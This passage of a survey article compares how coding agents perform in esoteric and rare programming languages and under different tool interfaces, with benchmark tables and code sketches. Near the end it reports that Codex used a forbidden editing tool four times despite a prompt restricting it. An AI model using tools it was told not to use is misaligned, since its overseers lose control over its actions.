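GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher in Scala than in Python, although the Stack contains 25 times as much Python. Popularity therefore didn't predict the scores, at least among established languages. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5 was trained on, and the Stack is so large that even the 0.1 percent written in Scala is a lot of code.

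A simplified calendar language gives stronger evidence, because it was also rare. It has fewer operators than the original and looks like ordinary function calls. Given a description of the language, GPT-3.5 got 63.9 percent of the hard calendar requests right in the simplified version and 22.0 percent in the original. The simplified language can express less, so expressiveness can't explain the improvement. Length alone doesn't explain it either. Shortening the social-network language by 42 percent, without making it look more like ordinary code, didn't improve the score on ordinary requests and raised the score on harder ones only from 23.2 to 31.7 percent.

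Bogin and colleagues conclude that a language's resemblance to ordinary code matters more than how common the language is. A model's programming knowledge seems to include patterns that carry over to any language with a similar structure.

Variables also made some difference. Compressing each example program into a single line lowered accuracy on the hard calendar requests from 70.0 to 60.4 percent, a loss of about ten of the 48 points by which Python led the original calendar language.

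### Eight symbols and a tape

The query programs were only a line or two long, and all the languages had convenient operations for the task. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses languages much further from ordinary code. Programmers invent such "esoteric" languages as puzzles or jokes, and almost nobody uses them for work. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play. Unlambda has functions but no variables.

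Brainfuck, the best known of the five, works on a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. The symbols `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and a comma and a full stop read and print a character. Square brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell is zero. The computer ignores all other characters, so these lines can include comments:

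```
[-]                      set this cell to zero
[->+<]                   add this cell to the next and leave zero here
[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]      copy this cell to the next
```

The last line needs a third cell because a program can only read a number by counting it down to zero, so it makes two copies and uses one to restore the original. Both spare cells must be empty beforehand, and the program finishes two cells to the right of where it started. The programmer has to keep track of all this without names for the cells. Numbers are also read as character codes, so the digit 5 appears as 53 and the program has to convert it before doing any arithmetic.

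Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, ranging from printing a greeting to classic algorithms such as finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The models they list solved 98.8 to 100 percent of the problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, models solved 0 to 11.2 percent, even with full documentation in the prompt, and none solved a problem outside the easiest quarter.

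GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck from the documentation alone. It solved 5 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. One of the researchers used the same documentation to write correct solutions to most of the problems, so it wasn't missing anything essential.

Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Examples helped much more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which includes Pyth, a very terse language derived from Python, raising the score from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. This fits Bogin and colleagues' finding that a model does better when a new language resembles one it knows.

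The models also failed differently depending on the language. Their Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave the wrong output, often because the pointer was at the wrong position on the tape. In Whitespace, every program failed before running because the models kept adding visible characters, such as an opening sentence in English.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The models in EsoLang-Bench could only write a program and wait for the results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same problems to coding agents. Each agent had a folder for its files, a shell and an interpreter for the esoteric language, which it could run any number of times. The prompt described the language's commands and a few common patterns.

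The agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order and could submit up to three programs for each. After each submission, it received the number of hidden tests the program had passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves. Its files stayed in the folder, so it could reuse earlier work. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

| Agent | Whitespace (of 80) | Shakespeare (of 80) | Befunge-98 (of 80) | Brainfuck (of 80) | Average (%) |
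|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3 |

The same six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents repair Python projects. Repeat sessions on the esoteric languages rarely changed a score by more than one problem.

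GPT-5.4's best scores in EsoLang-Bench had been 5 in Brainfuck, 9 in Befunge-98, 2 in Shakespeare and 0 in Whitespace. Both studies used the same model, so extra training can't explain the jump, which in Brainfuck was from 5 problems to 79. The setups differed in several ways, including the documentation, the number of test runs and the chance to build on earlier solutions.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing the language themselves and instead wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique called metaprogramming. The agents' logs show that this was an important reason for the improvement.

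Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which could be negative and have a sum as large as 1,000, too large for one cell. Opus's 1,884-character handwritten program failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests.

The following sketch shows the principle in a much simpler form:

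```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.at = "", 0

    def go(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.at
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.at = cell

    def move(self, source, target):
        self.go(source); self.code += "[-"
        self.go(target); self.code += "+"
        self.go(source); self.code += "]"
```

Calling `move(0, 1)` produces `[->+<]`, the second line of the Brainfuck example. Calling `move(3, 17)` produces a similar loop with 14 steps in each direction. Python counts the steps and keeps track of the position, so the agent no longer has to.

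Opus's library could also copy numbers, produce branches and reserve a group of cells for a number's sign and decimal digits. With one digit per cell, the limit of 255 no longer mattered. GPT-5.4 wrote a similarly structured library. When a generated program failed, the agents corrected the Python and regenerated the program instead of editing thousands of symbols by hand.

In a separate session with looser rules, Opus had to find the least common multiple of two numbers. It planned to combine its existing routines for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. It also had to decide whether one word was a rotation of another. The usual shortcut is to write the first word twice and search for the second inside it. Opus judged that this search would be hard to write in Brainfuck, so it chose to try every rotation instead.

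### What happened without the generators

To find out how much the generators contributed, Sharma and colleagues required GPT-5.4 and Opus to write the esoteric language directly. In other runs, they let the agents write generators, but only in Python, JavaScript or Rust. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | No generator |
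|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |

Without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 50 fewer problems and Opus 37 fewer. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell by tens of percentage points. The choice of generator language made little difference, except that Opus did somewhat worse with Rust. All three generator languages are widely used, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents would do if the generator language were unfamiliar too.

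The drop may overstate the value of generators, because the researchers enforced the rule by removing the agent's shell, which also kept it from using short Python scripts to work out expected answers or run batches of tests. The runs with different generator languages don't separate the benefit of these scripts from the benefit of generators.

The ban limited how each agent could use its training but didn't change the training itself. GPT-5.4 had the same knowledge of Python when it solved 29 problems as when it solved 79. This supports the view that interface and knowledge depend on each other.

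The weaker agents' results support the same conclusion. Haiku was allowed to write generators but solved only 4 Brainfuck problems, so doing so added at most 4 to its total. For Sonnet, the maximum gain is 12.

The strongest agents could write programs in the Shakespeare language directly, without relying on generators as they did for Brainfuck. When Sharma and Chopra checked, GitHub listed only 11 projects under Shakespeare's topic tag, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 684,596 for Python. GPT-5.4 still solved all 80 problems in Shakespeare. A strong agent can apparently learn a very rare language in one session if its programs are reasonably short and the agent can test them.

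The Whitespace results are harder to interpret. Opus wrote an 84-line Python program to generate Whitespace before it attempted the first problem. Sharma and colleagues say in one place that agents can write Whitespace directly, and in another that they need a generator because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters.

### Written advice and working code

Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini might have done badly because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't write a good one. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving them advice drawn from Opus's successful work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable routines and test difficult cases such as zero and negative numbers. In other runs, the agents received similar advice and a small library of working Python code that contained no solutions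 to the problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference. With the library, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had solved without help, and GPT-5.4 mini solved about ten times as many as before. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents could follow the strategy but had trouble building the code to carry it out. In the logs, agents given only the advice often wrote a generator, but it produced faulty Brainfuck, or they went back to editing the output by hand.

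These results partly support the view that the gain comes from running working software, because code helped where a description of the same method did not. But Haiku had the same code and gained almost nothing. An agent still has to choose routines, combine them into a solution and test the result, which Haiku apparently couldn't do reliably.

The Befunge-98 result may have a different explanation. That library consisted of a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, with no routines for generating them. The agents already had an interpreter, so it's unclear why the simulator helped GPT-5.4 mini solve 53 more problems. The simulator may have been easier to call from a test script, or the model may have learned more about the language from the simulator's source code than from the prompt.

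More test runs didn't make up for a lack of skill either. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages and Sonnet only in Befunge-98. Haiku solved very few problems however many runs it had. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, because later problems took few tokens once it had a method that worked.

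### Unfamiliar or awkward

The fall from 100 percent in Python to 11 percent or less in EsoLang-Bench looks like strong evidence for programming knowledge. But esoteric languages are also awkward to write, even for someone who knows them well. In Python, adding two numbers takes one line:

```python
print(sum(map(int, input().split())))
```

Opus's Brainfuck program for the same task was more than 600 times as long. Suppose a model gets each character right 99.99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would write a correct 40-character program 99.6 percent of the time, but a correct 10,000-character program only 37 percent of the time. Models don't make errors this evenly, but the example shows how a language that requires long programs could lower scores even if the model knew it almost perfectly.

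Brainfuck and Python have equal computing power, but an agent can specify far more in one action with Python. Switching between them therefore changes the interface as well as the model's familiarity with it, so comparing an agent's results in the two languages doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. The same problem arises when the agent uses a familiar language to write a program that generates the Brainfuck code, because that language also provides names, functions and ordinary numbers.

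Sharma and Chopra are inconsistent about whether the deliberately strange syntax or the lack of training data matters more. When they describe their design, they call the syntax more important. In an appendix, they argue that the lack of data is probably the main cause, because models can solve olympiad problems and make mathematical discoveries, which are much harder than these exercises. But that argument concerns the difficulty of the ideas, and a program can be hard to write even when the idea is simple. They acknowledge that settling the matter would take an invented language with syntax only as complex as a familiar language's.

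Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested models on Cangjie, a new but conventional general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. They translated 155 of HumanEval's short Python exercises. In one test, each model had to answer from memory, and in another it could search the documentation first. In the fullest version, an agent had up to 15 turns to search the documentation, run code and try again.

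| Model | From memory (%) | With repeated searches (%) | With searches and execution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

An unfamiliar language is enough to make performance collapse, since two capable models working from memory got almost nothing right in a language with ordinary loops, variables and functions. Sharma and colleagues put typical scores for recent models on the Python originals at 95 to 100 percent, so agents with documentation and execution recovered most of the loss, but not all of it.

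The agents' remaining errors were mainly in their use of Cangjie. Between 89 and 95 percent of their final programs that compiled were also correct, which suggests that the models' knowledge of how to solve the problems carried over to the new language. When Shen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-Max from running and checking its code, its score fell from 73.6 to 53.6 percent.

Models can fail in similar ways on rare languages that people use for real work. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating algebraic formulas. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for the two test sets that depend on FORM's own idioms. On the third, whose problems are closer to generic symbolic programming, three large models completed between 37.5 and 46.9 percent of the tasks.

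Models can even do better in an unfamiliar language than in Python if the language suits the task. *Anka* (2025) describes a new data-processing language with exactly one way to write each operation. Code written in Anka scored 95.8 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for Python, and on tasks with several steps the scores were 100 and 60 percent. However, Anka was designed for this kind of task, and its commands use words such as FILTER and WHERE, which models have already seen in other languages.

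A cleaner way to vary familiarity is to change only a language's symbols. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes two such changes. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators. The other replaces the operators with characters from a nearly forgotten script, so a program looks strange but works as before. Neither changes what the language can express. However, the experiment tests whether models can reason about what such programs do, not whether they can write them.

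These studies show how well models write unfamiliar languages, but none compares code with structured calls, so they don't show how much of code's advantage an agent would keep in an unfamiliar language. To measure that, researchers could give an agent the same tools through JSON, ordinary Python, and a version of Python with unfamiliar symbols and a manual. If the modified Python still beat JSON by nearly as much as ordinary Python did, most of code's advantage would come from the interface rather than familiarity with Python.

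## What happens when the same model gets different interfaces

Researchers have given the same model the same tools through JSON and through ordinary Python. Because the model is the same, a difference in scores can't come from one model planning better than another, but it can still come from the model having had more practice with one format during training.

### 309 requests in JSON and in Python

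For *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, published in August 2026, Patel and colleagues tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 requests from BFCL, the function-calling test. With JSON, the model received descriptions of the available functions and wrote structured calls. With Python, it received the same functions as a module and wrote one script that called them. A request for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square might lead to this script:

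```python
from stubs import circumference, area_square

print(circumference(radius=7))
print(area_square(side=5))
```

A response counted as correct if it contained every required call with the right arguments. The functions only returned their arguments, so `circumference(radius=7)` returned the radius, not the circumference. The harness ran each script once, so if the script crashed, the model scored zero and could not read the error and try again.

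Patel and colleagues also ran two smaller tests. One had 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which a later call needs a value worked out from an earlier one. The other had 32 tasks, each with 7 to 48 independent calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

| Model | Main test, JSON | Main test, Python | Chains, JSON | Chains, Python | Many calls, JSON | Many calls, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
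| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
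| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 71.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

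On the main test, ten of the 14 models scored higher with Python than with JSON, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same with both. But the average over all 14 was lower with Python (77.0 percent) than with JSON (78.6 percent), because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python. Without those three, the average is 82.3 percent with Python and 78.0 percent with JSON.

Most of the individual gains are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, which is about four or five points either way. Only GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained enough for the ranges around their two scores not to overlap. Both gained 10.6 points, but from JSON scores well below that of the much older GPT-4o.

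### Wrongly written line breaks

The three models that did badly with Python made the same mistake. They had to put their script inside a quoted shell command, and they wrote it like this:

```bash
python3 -c 'import json\nfrom stubs import area_square'
```

Programmers often write `\n` for a line break inside quoted text, but here Python receives the backslash and the letter as part of the program and reports a syntax error. The prompt included an instruction to use real line breaks. One-line scripts ran normally.

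GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, makes the mistake, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model released in August 2025, does not. This conflicts with Patel and colleagues' conclusion that success with Python depends on a model's generation. They suggest that a fix entered OpenAI's training data between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5, but GPT-5 was released first.

The mistake also seems to depend on the harness. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini scored 86.5 and 80.8 percent with Python on the chains, and both solved all 32 tasks with many calls. In the paper's examples from those two tests, the model passes its script directly to a Python tool rather than inside a shell command. If this was true throughout both tests, these two models could write longer scripts and failed only at quoting them for the shell. An ordinary agent would also have seen the syntax error and could have corrected it on its next turn.

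The line breaks may also explain an odd result in the main test. A program should suit requests that need several independent calls, but Python averaged 14.1 points lower than JSON in the two largest categories of such requests. If three of the 14 models failed every such request, the average would fall by about 18 points, more than enough to account for the loss.

Python's largest gain, from 73.1 to 83.0 percent, came on a set of real user requests that do not need parallel calls. A loop helps little with these, so the gain more likely comes from the models' familiarity with Python functions, although the test cannot confirm this.

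### Long chains and many calls

Patel and colleagues report that Python's lead over JSON grew with the length of a chain and reached 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more calls. That figure is based on very few tasks, since only 10 of the 52 chains had 13 or more calls and 35 had five or fewer. Across all 52 chains, six models did better with Python, seven did better with JSON and one did equally well with both. The average score was 87.9 percent with JSON and 85.3 percent with Python. Without GPT-4.1, which scored 57.7 points lower with Python because of its line breaks, the averages were 87.1 percent with JSON and 88.8 percent with Python.

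The paper's text also says that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with Python as with JSON in every test, but its results contradict this. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 46 chains right with JSON and 38 with Python, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one fewer task with Python. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13 and 15 points with Python.

Even those two gains don't show that programs are better at passing results from one call to the next, because the functions had no results to pass. One task asks for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. In the published example, the script calls the circumference function, gets the radius back, and then calculates the circumference with Python's mathematics library. A model using JSON couldn't run Python, so the gains on the chain test may come more from running code than from storing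 results in variables.

With many independent calls, ten of the 14 models had perfect scores in both formats, so the test couldn't separate them. GPT-5 showed the clearest difference, completing 23 of the 32 tasks with JSON and 31 with Python. It began to leave out calls when a task needed more than 13. The limit on JSON calls depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5's was about 70, which Patel and colleagues at one point describe as a structural limit of JSON calling, but GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON.

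Python saved tokens only on large batches. Below about 26 calls, it used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing scripts were longer. At 48 calls, Python used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. On the chains, 13 of the 14 models finished sooner with Python, taking 32 to 96 percent as long as they did with JSON. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with Python because it reasoned at length before writing its script.

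The researchers also added irrelevant functions until the model had 128 to choose from. Averaging their results over the 14 models shows that JSON's score fell from 83.6 percent with only the relevant functions to 81.3 percent with all 128, while Python's rose from 72.6 to 78.1 percent. They conclude that Python copes better with the added functions, but JSON still scored higher with all 128. It's also hard to see why irrelevant functions should help a model write Python, and with only 31 tasks in each version, the rise may be partly chance.

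Because the functions only returned their arguments, the study measures whether models write correct calls, not whether they finish tasks. It doesn't test what people value most in code actions, such as filtering a large result or reacting to an error. In some of the tasks with many calls, models gave the right final answer without calling anything, by naming from memory the countries with the largest populations. The study does show that most recent models can write their calls in Python with no loss of accuracy, and often with a small gain.

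### Tools built for a language model

Researchers usually test software-repair agents on SWE-bench, which takes reported faults from popular Python projects and runs hidden tests on the agent's repair. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) used this benchmark in *SWE-agent* to test whether a language model works better with tools designed for it than with an ordinary Linux shell.

SWE-agent kept the shell and added a few simple commands. Some searched for files and text. If a search found more than 50 matches, it listed none and suggested a narrower search. Another command opened a file in a window of 100 numbered lines. The edit command replaced a range of those lines and checked the new version for syntax errors. If there were any, it rejected the change and explained why. Otherwise, it displayed the new version.

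An agent with only a shell can make the same changes, but less conveniently. It might edit a file with this command:

```bash
sed -i 's/total > 3/total > 3 and same_power/' solver.py
```

The command replaces the text `total > 3` if it appears in the file and otherwise leaves the file unchanged. It prints nothing in either case, so the model has to look at the file again to find out whether the text was replaced. Changes that span several lines are even more awkward, and a model may rewrite the whole file instead.

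SWE-agent's special tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of 300 tasks by seven to nine percentage points over the shell alone. With a worked example in the prompt, the model solved 18.0 percent of the tasks using SWE-agent and 11.0 percent using only the shell. Without the example, it solved 16.3 and 7.3 percent. Later papers often quote a difference of 10.7 points, which compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

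Yang, Jimenez and colleagues also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time. One percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0 |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
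| File window of 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7 |
| All earlier output kept in the prompt | 15.0 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent did no better than one with a plain shell, even though it still had the search commands and the file window. The model also solved fewer tasks with a badly designed search command than with no search commands. The command showed one match at a time, as many text editors do, and the model tended to step through every match and use up its budget.

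These results show that an interface can help a model without expanding what it can do. Everything SWE-agent's commands could do was also possible in the shell, but they made common operations shorter and reported the outcome, which helped a model that made many mistakes. In just over half of its runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the syntax check rejected. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but after one rejection that fell to 57.2 percent.

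### The return of the plain shell

In 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model gets only bash, and each command runs in a new process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The team reports that it solves more than 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked. The team now thinks most of its special tools from 2024 are unnecessary because models have become more capable.

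The 74 percent result shows that an agent can do well without those tools, though adding them might still raise the score. The rise from 18 percent doesn't measure the effect of removing them, because the models and the set of tasks changed too.

Scores with the plain shell have continued to rise. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led the benchmark's official shell-only ranking with 76.8 percent (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0 percent with mini-SWE-agent on *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 96.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2 percent. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because there is so little left to measure.

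Some of this rise may come from memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions have ended up in training data. A model that has memorized a fix depends little on its interface, so contamination would also make the differences between interfaces look smaller than they are.

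A model in a "shell only" setup may still make structured calls. The first version of mini-SWE-agent picked commands out of the model's written reply, while the second receives them as tool calls. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions may not be comparable.

### Where special tools still help

A few models have results both with a plain shell and with a coding agent from their own developer. Some of these results favor the shell and others favor the coding agent. The table includes SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The SWE-Bench Pro results come from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, which used a simple terminal harness called Terminus-2.

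| Model | Benchmark | Plain shell (%) | Developer's agent (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 85.8 (Claude Code) | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6 | 76.4 (Codex) | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5 | 54.7 (Codex) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3 | 50.7 (Codex) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4-nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4 | 52.1 (Codex) | CAIS |

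In Vals AI's tests, the developers' agents also did much less work. Claude Opus 4.8 took a little over two minutes and cost $0.67 per task in Claude Code, compared with nine and a half minutes and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. The lower scores may simply reflect the shorter runs.

On the harder benchmark, OpenAI's models did better in Codex than in the plain terminal, and the gap was largest for the small models. CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points for the older GPT-5. These models may have had a lot of practice with Codex's own tools. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 56.7 percent in the plain terminal, slightly above the 53.4 percent Anthropic reports. Newer models may also behave differently, since OpenAI says frontier models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

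Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, lists six models with scores in both SWE-agent and its smaller successor, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in both, with 78.2 percent in SWE-agent and 77.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0 percent in SWE-agent and 68.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

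A more controlled experiment changed only the way the agent read and edited code. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) started from SWE-agent, in which a model refers to code by line number or by quoting the text to be replaced. The new interface lets the model name a function or class instead. For example, the model can retrieve the method `User.load` and replace or delete it without copying the old text. The software finds the method, adjusts the indentation and rejects any change that would break the syntax.

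| Model | Text editing (%) | Editing by name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 13.0 |

GPT-5-nano doubled its score on SWE-bench Verified when it switched from text editing to the new tools. The number of tasks it ended without changing any code fell from 233 of 500 to 36. It could evidently work out many of the repairs but couldn't get them into the files by text editing. GPT-5 rarely had this problem and solved six more tasks with the new tools. Qwen3-8B also made fewer editing errors, but its score didn't improve, probably because it couldn't work out the repairs.

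A better interface therefore helped the mid-range model most, which fits the view that interface and knowledge depend on each other. This also helps explain why the advantage of special tools shrank after 2024. As models got better at editing through a shell, they made fewer of the mistakes that the tools prevent.

### Three interfaces for two coding agents

In July 2026, Yang, Yu and Desell compared special tools, a shell and a code tool within the same agents. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three interfaces:

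- its default tools, which include a shell and tools for reading and editing files
- a shell with tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them
- a single tool that runs Python and bash and keeps its session between calls

The agents attempted 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computation tasks that the researchers wrote, such as cleaning data, training small statistical models and listing all solutions to a puzzle. Each agent attempted every task three times with each interface, for a total of 3,474 runs. The researchers deleted each project's history so that agents couldn't look up the official repair, and they added the hidden tests only after the agent had finished.

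The table compares the code tool with the shell on computation tasks and with the default tools on repairs, in each case the cheaper of the other two interfaces. Costs are adjusted for caching, because otherwise the price of a run depends on which runs came before it.

| Task and agent | Pass rate (points) | Cost (%) | Input tokens (%) | Output tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6 | −33.6 | −2.9 |
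| Computation, Codex | +2.5 | −6.7 | −15.8 | −2.7 |
| Repair, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4 | +26.0 | +39.9 |
| Repair, Codex | +0.3 | −19.9 | −24.8 | −0.7 |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. The cost savings were significant for computation with Claude Code and for repairs with Codex, but the 6.7 percent saving for computation with Codex was not, nor was the 14.4 percent cost increase for repairs with Claude Code (p = 0.12).

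Claude wrote about 40 percent more output when it repaired software with the code tool, a highly significant difference. With its default tools, it can state the old text and the new text in one edit. With the code tool, it must write a Python script that opens the file, makes the replacement and saves the result. The extra output was larger on tasks with more editing. But much of the extra cost came from long runs that failed. On the 49 repairs that Claude usually completed with every interface, the code tool cost only 4.1 percent more.

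Codex's repairs cost less with the code tool because it read less output. It gave about 18 responses per run with either interface, but it made 17.1 tool calls with the code tool and 22.9 with its default tools, because one script could do several searches. It also kept the code tool's output shorter. In one Django task, a broad search with the default tools matched a lot of unrelated data and returned the maximum of about 40,000 characters, while a narrower search with the code tool returned about 1,500.

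Codex could have written the same scripts in the shell, yet the shell was its most expensive interface for repairs, costing 4.8 percent more than the default tools. The three interfaces seem to have encouraged different habits, even though the model could have worked the same way with all of them. The result for Codex depends on it following instructions, since Yang, Yu and Desell could restrict its tools only through the prompt. In a check of 110 logs from its repair runs, Codex used the editing tool four times when it was assigned the code tool and forbidden to edit any other way, compared with 344 times when the editing tool was allowed.

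### Every option could run code

Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the choice of interface affects how the agent reaches an answer and at what cost, but not the answer itself. That holds only among interfaces like theirs, which all let the agent run code. They give this shared ability as one reason the computation tasks don't favour the code tool.

Because the agent can run code in every condition, all four explanations for code's advantage predict similar pass rates. With any of the three interfaces, the agent can write loops and store values, apply what it knows about Python and bash, run programs exactly, and call existing software. The tie therefore isn't evidence against the importance of code, and it doesn't help to choose between the explanations.

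Most of the tasks were also too easy or too hard to show a difference between interfaces. In computation, Claude usually passed 92 of the 93 tasks with all three interfaces, and Codex passed 89. In repair, Claude usually passed 49 of the 100 tasks and failed 42 with every interface, while Codex passed 42 and failed 49. For each agent, the outcome depended on the interface in only nine repairs.

Some of the repairs that always failed may have been impossible to pass. Vals AI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves 77.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, but in this study it usually solved no more than 58 of the 100 repairs with any interface. The study used a different mix of projects, which may have been harder. Its harness also recorded a failure whenever the hidden tests couldn't be added cleanly or the test software couldn't find them. A task with either problem will fail with every interface,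 which makes the interfaces look equal.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the pass rates are the same. For repairs with Claude Code, the code tool scored 1.7 points lower, with a p-value of 0.47. These numbers roughly imply a range from about six points lower to three points higher. The study is too small to rule out a six-point loss, which would matter to a company that runs thousands of repairs.

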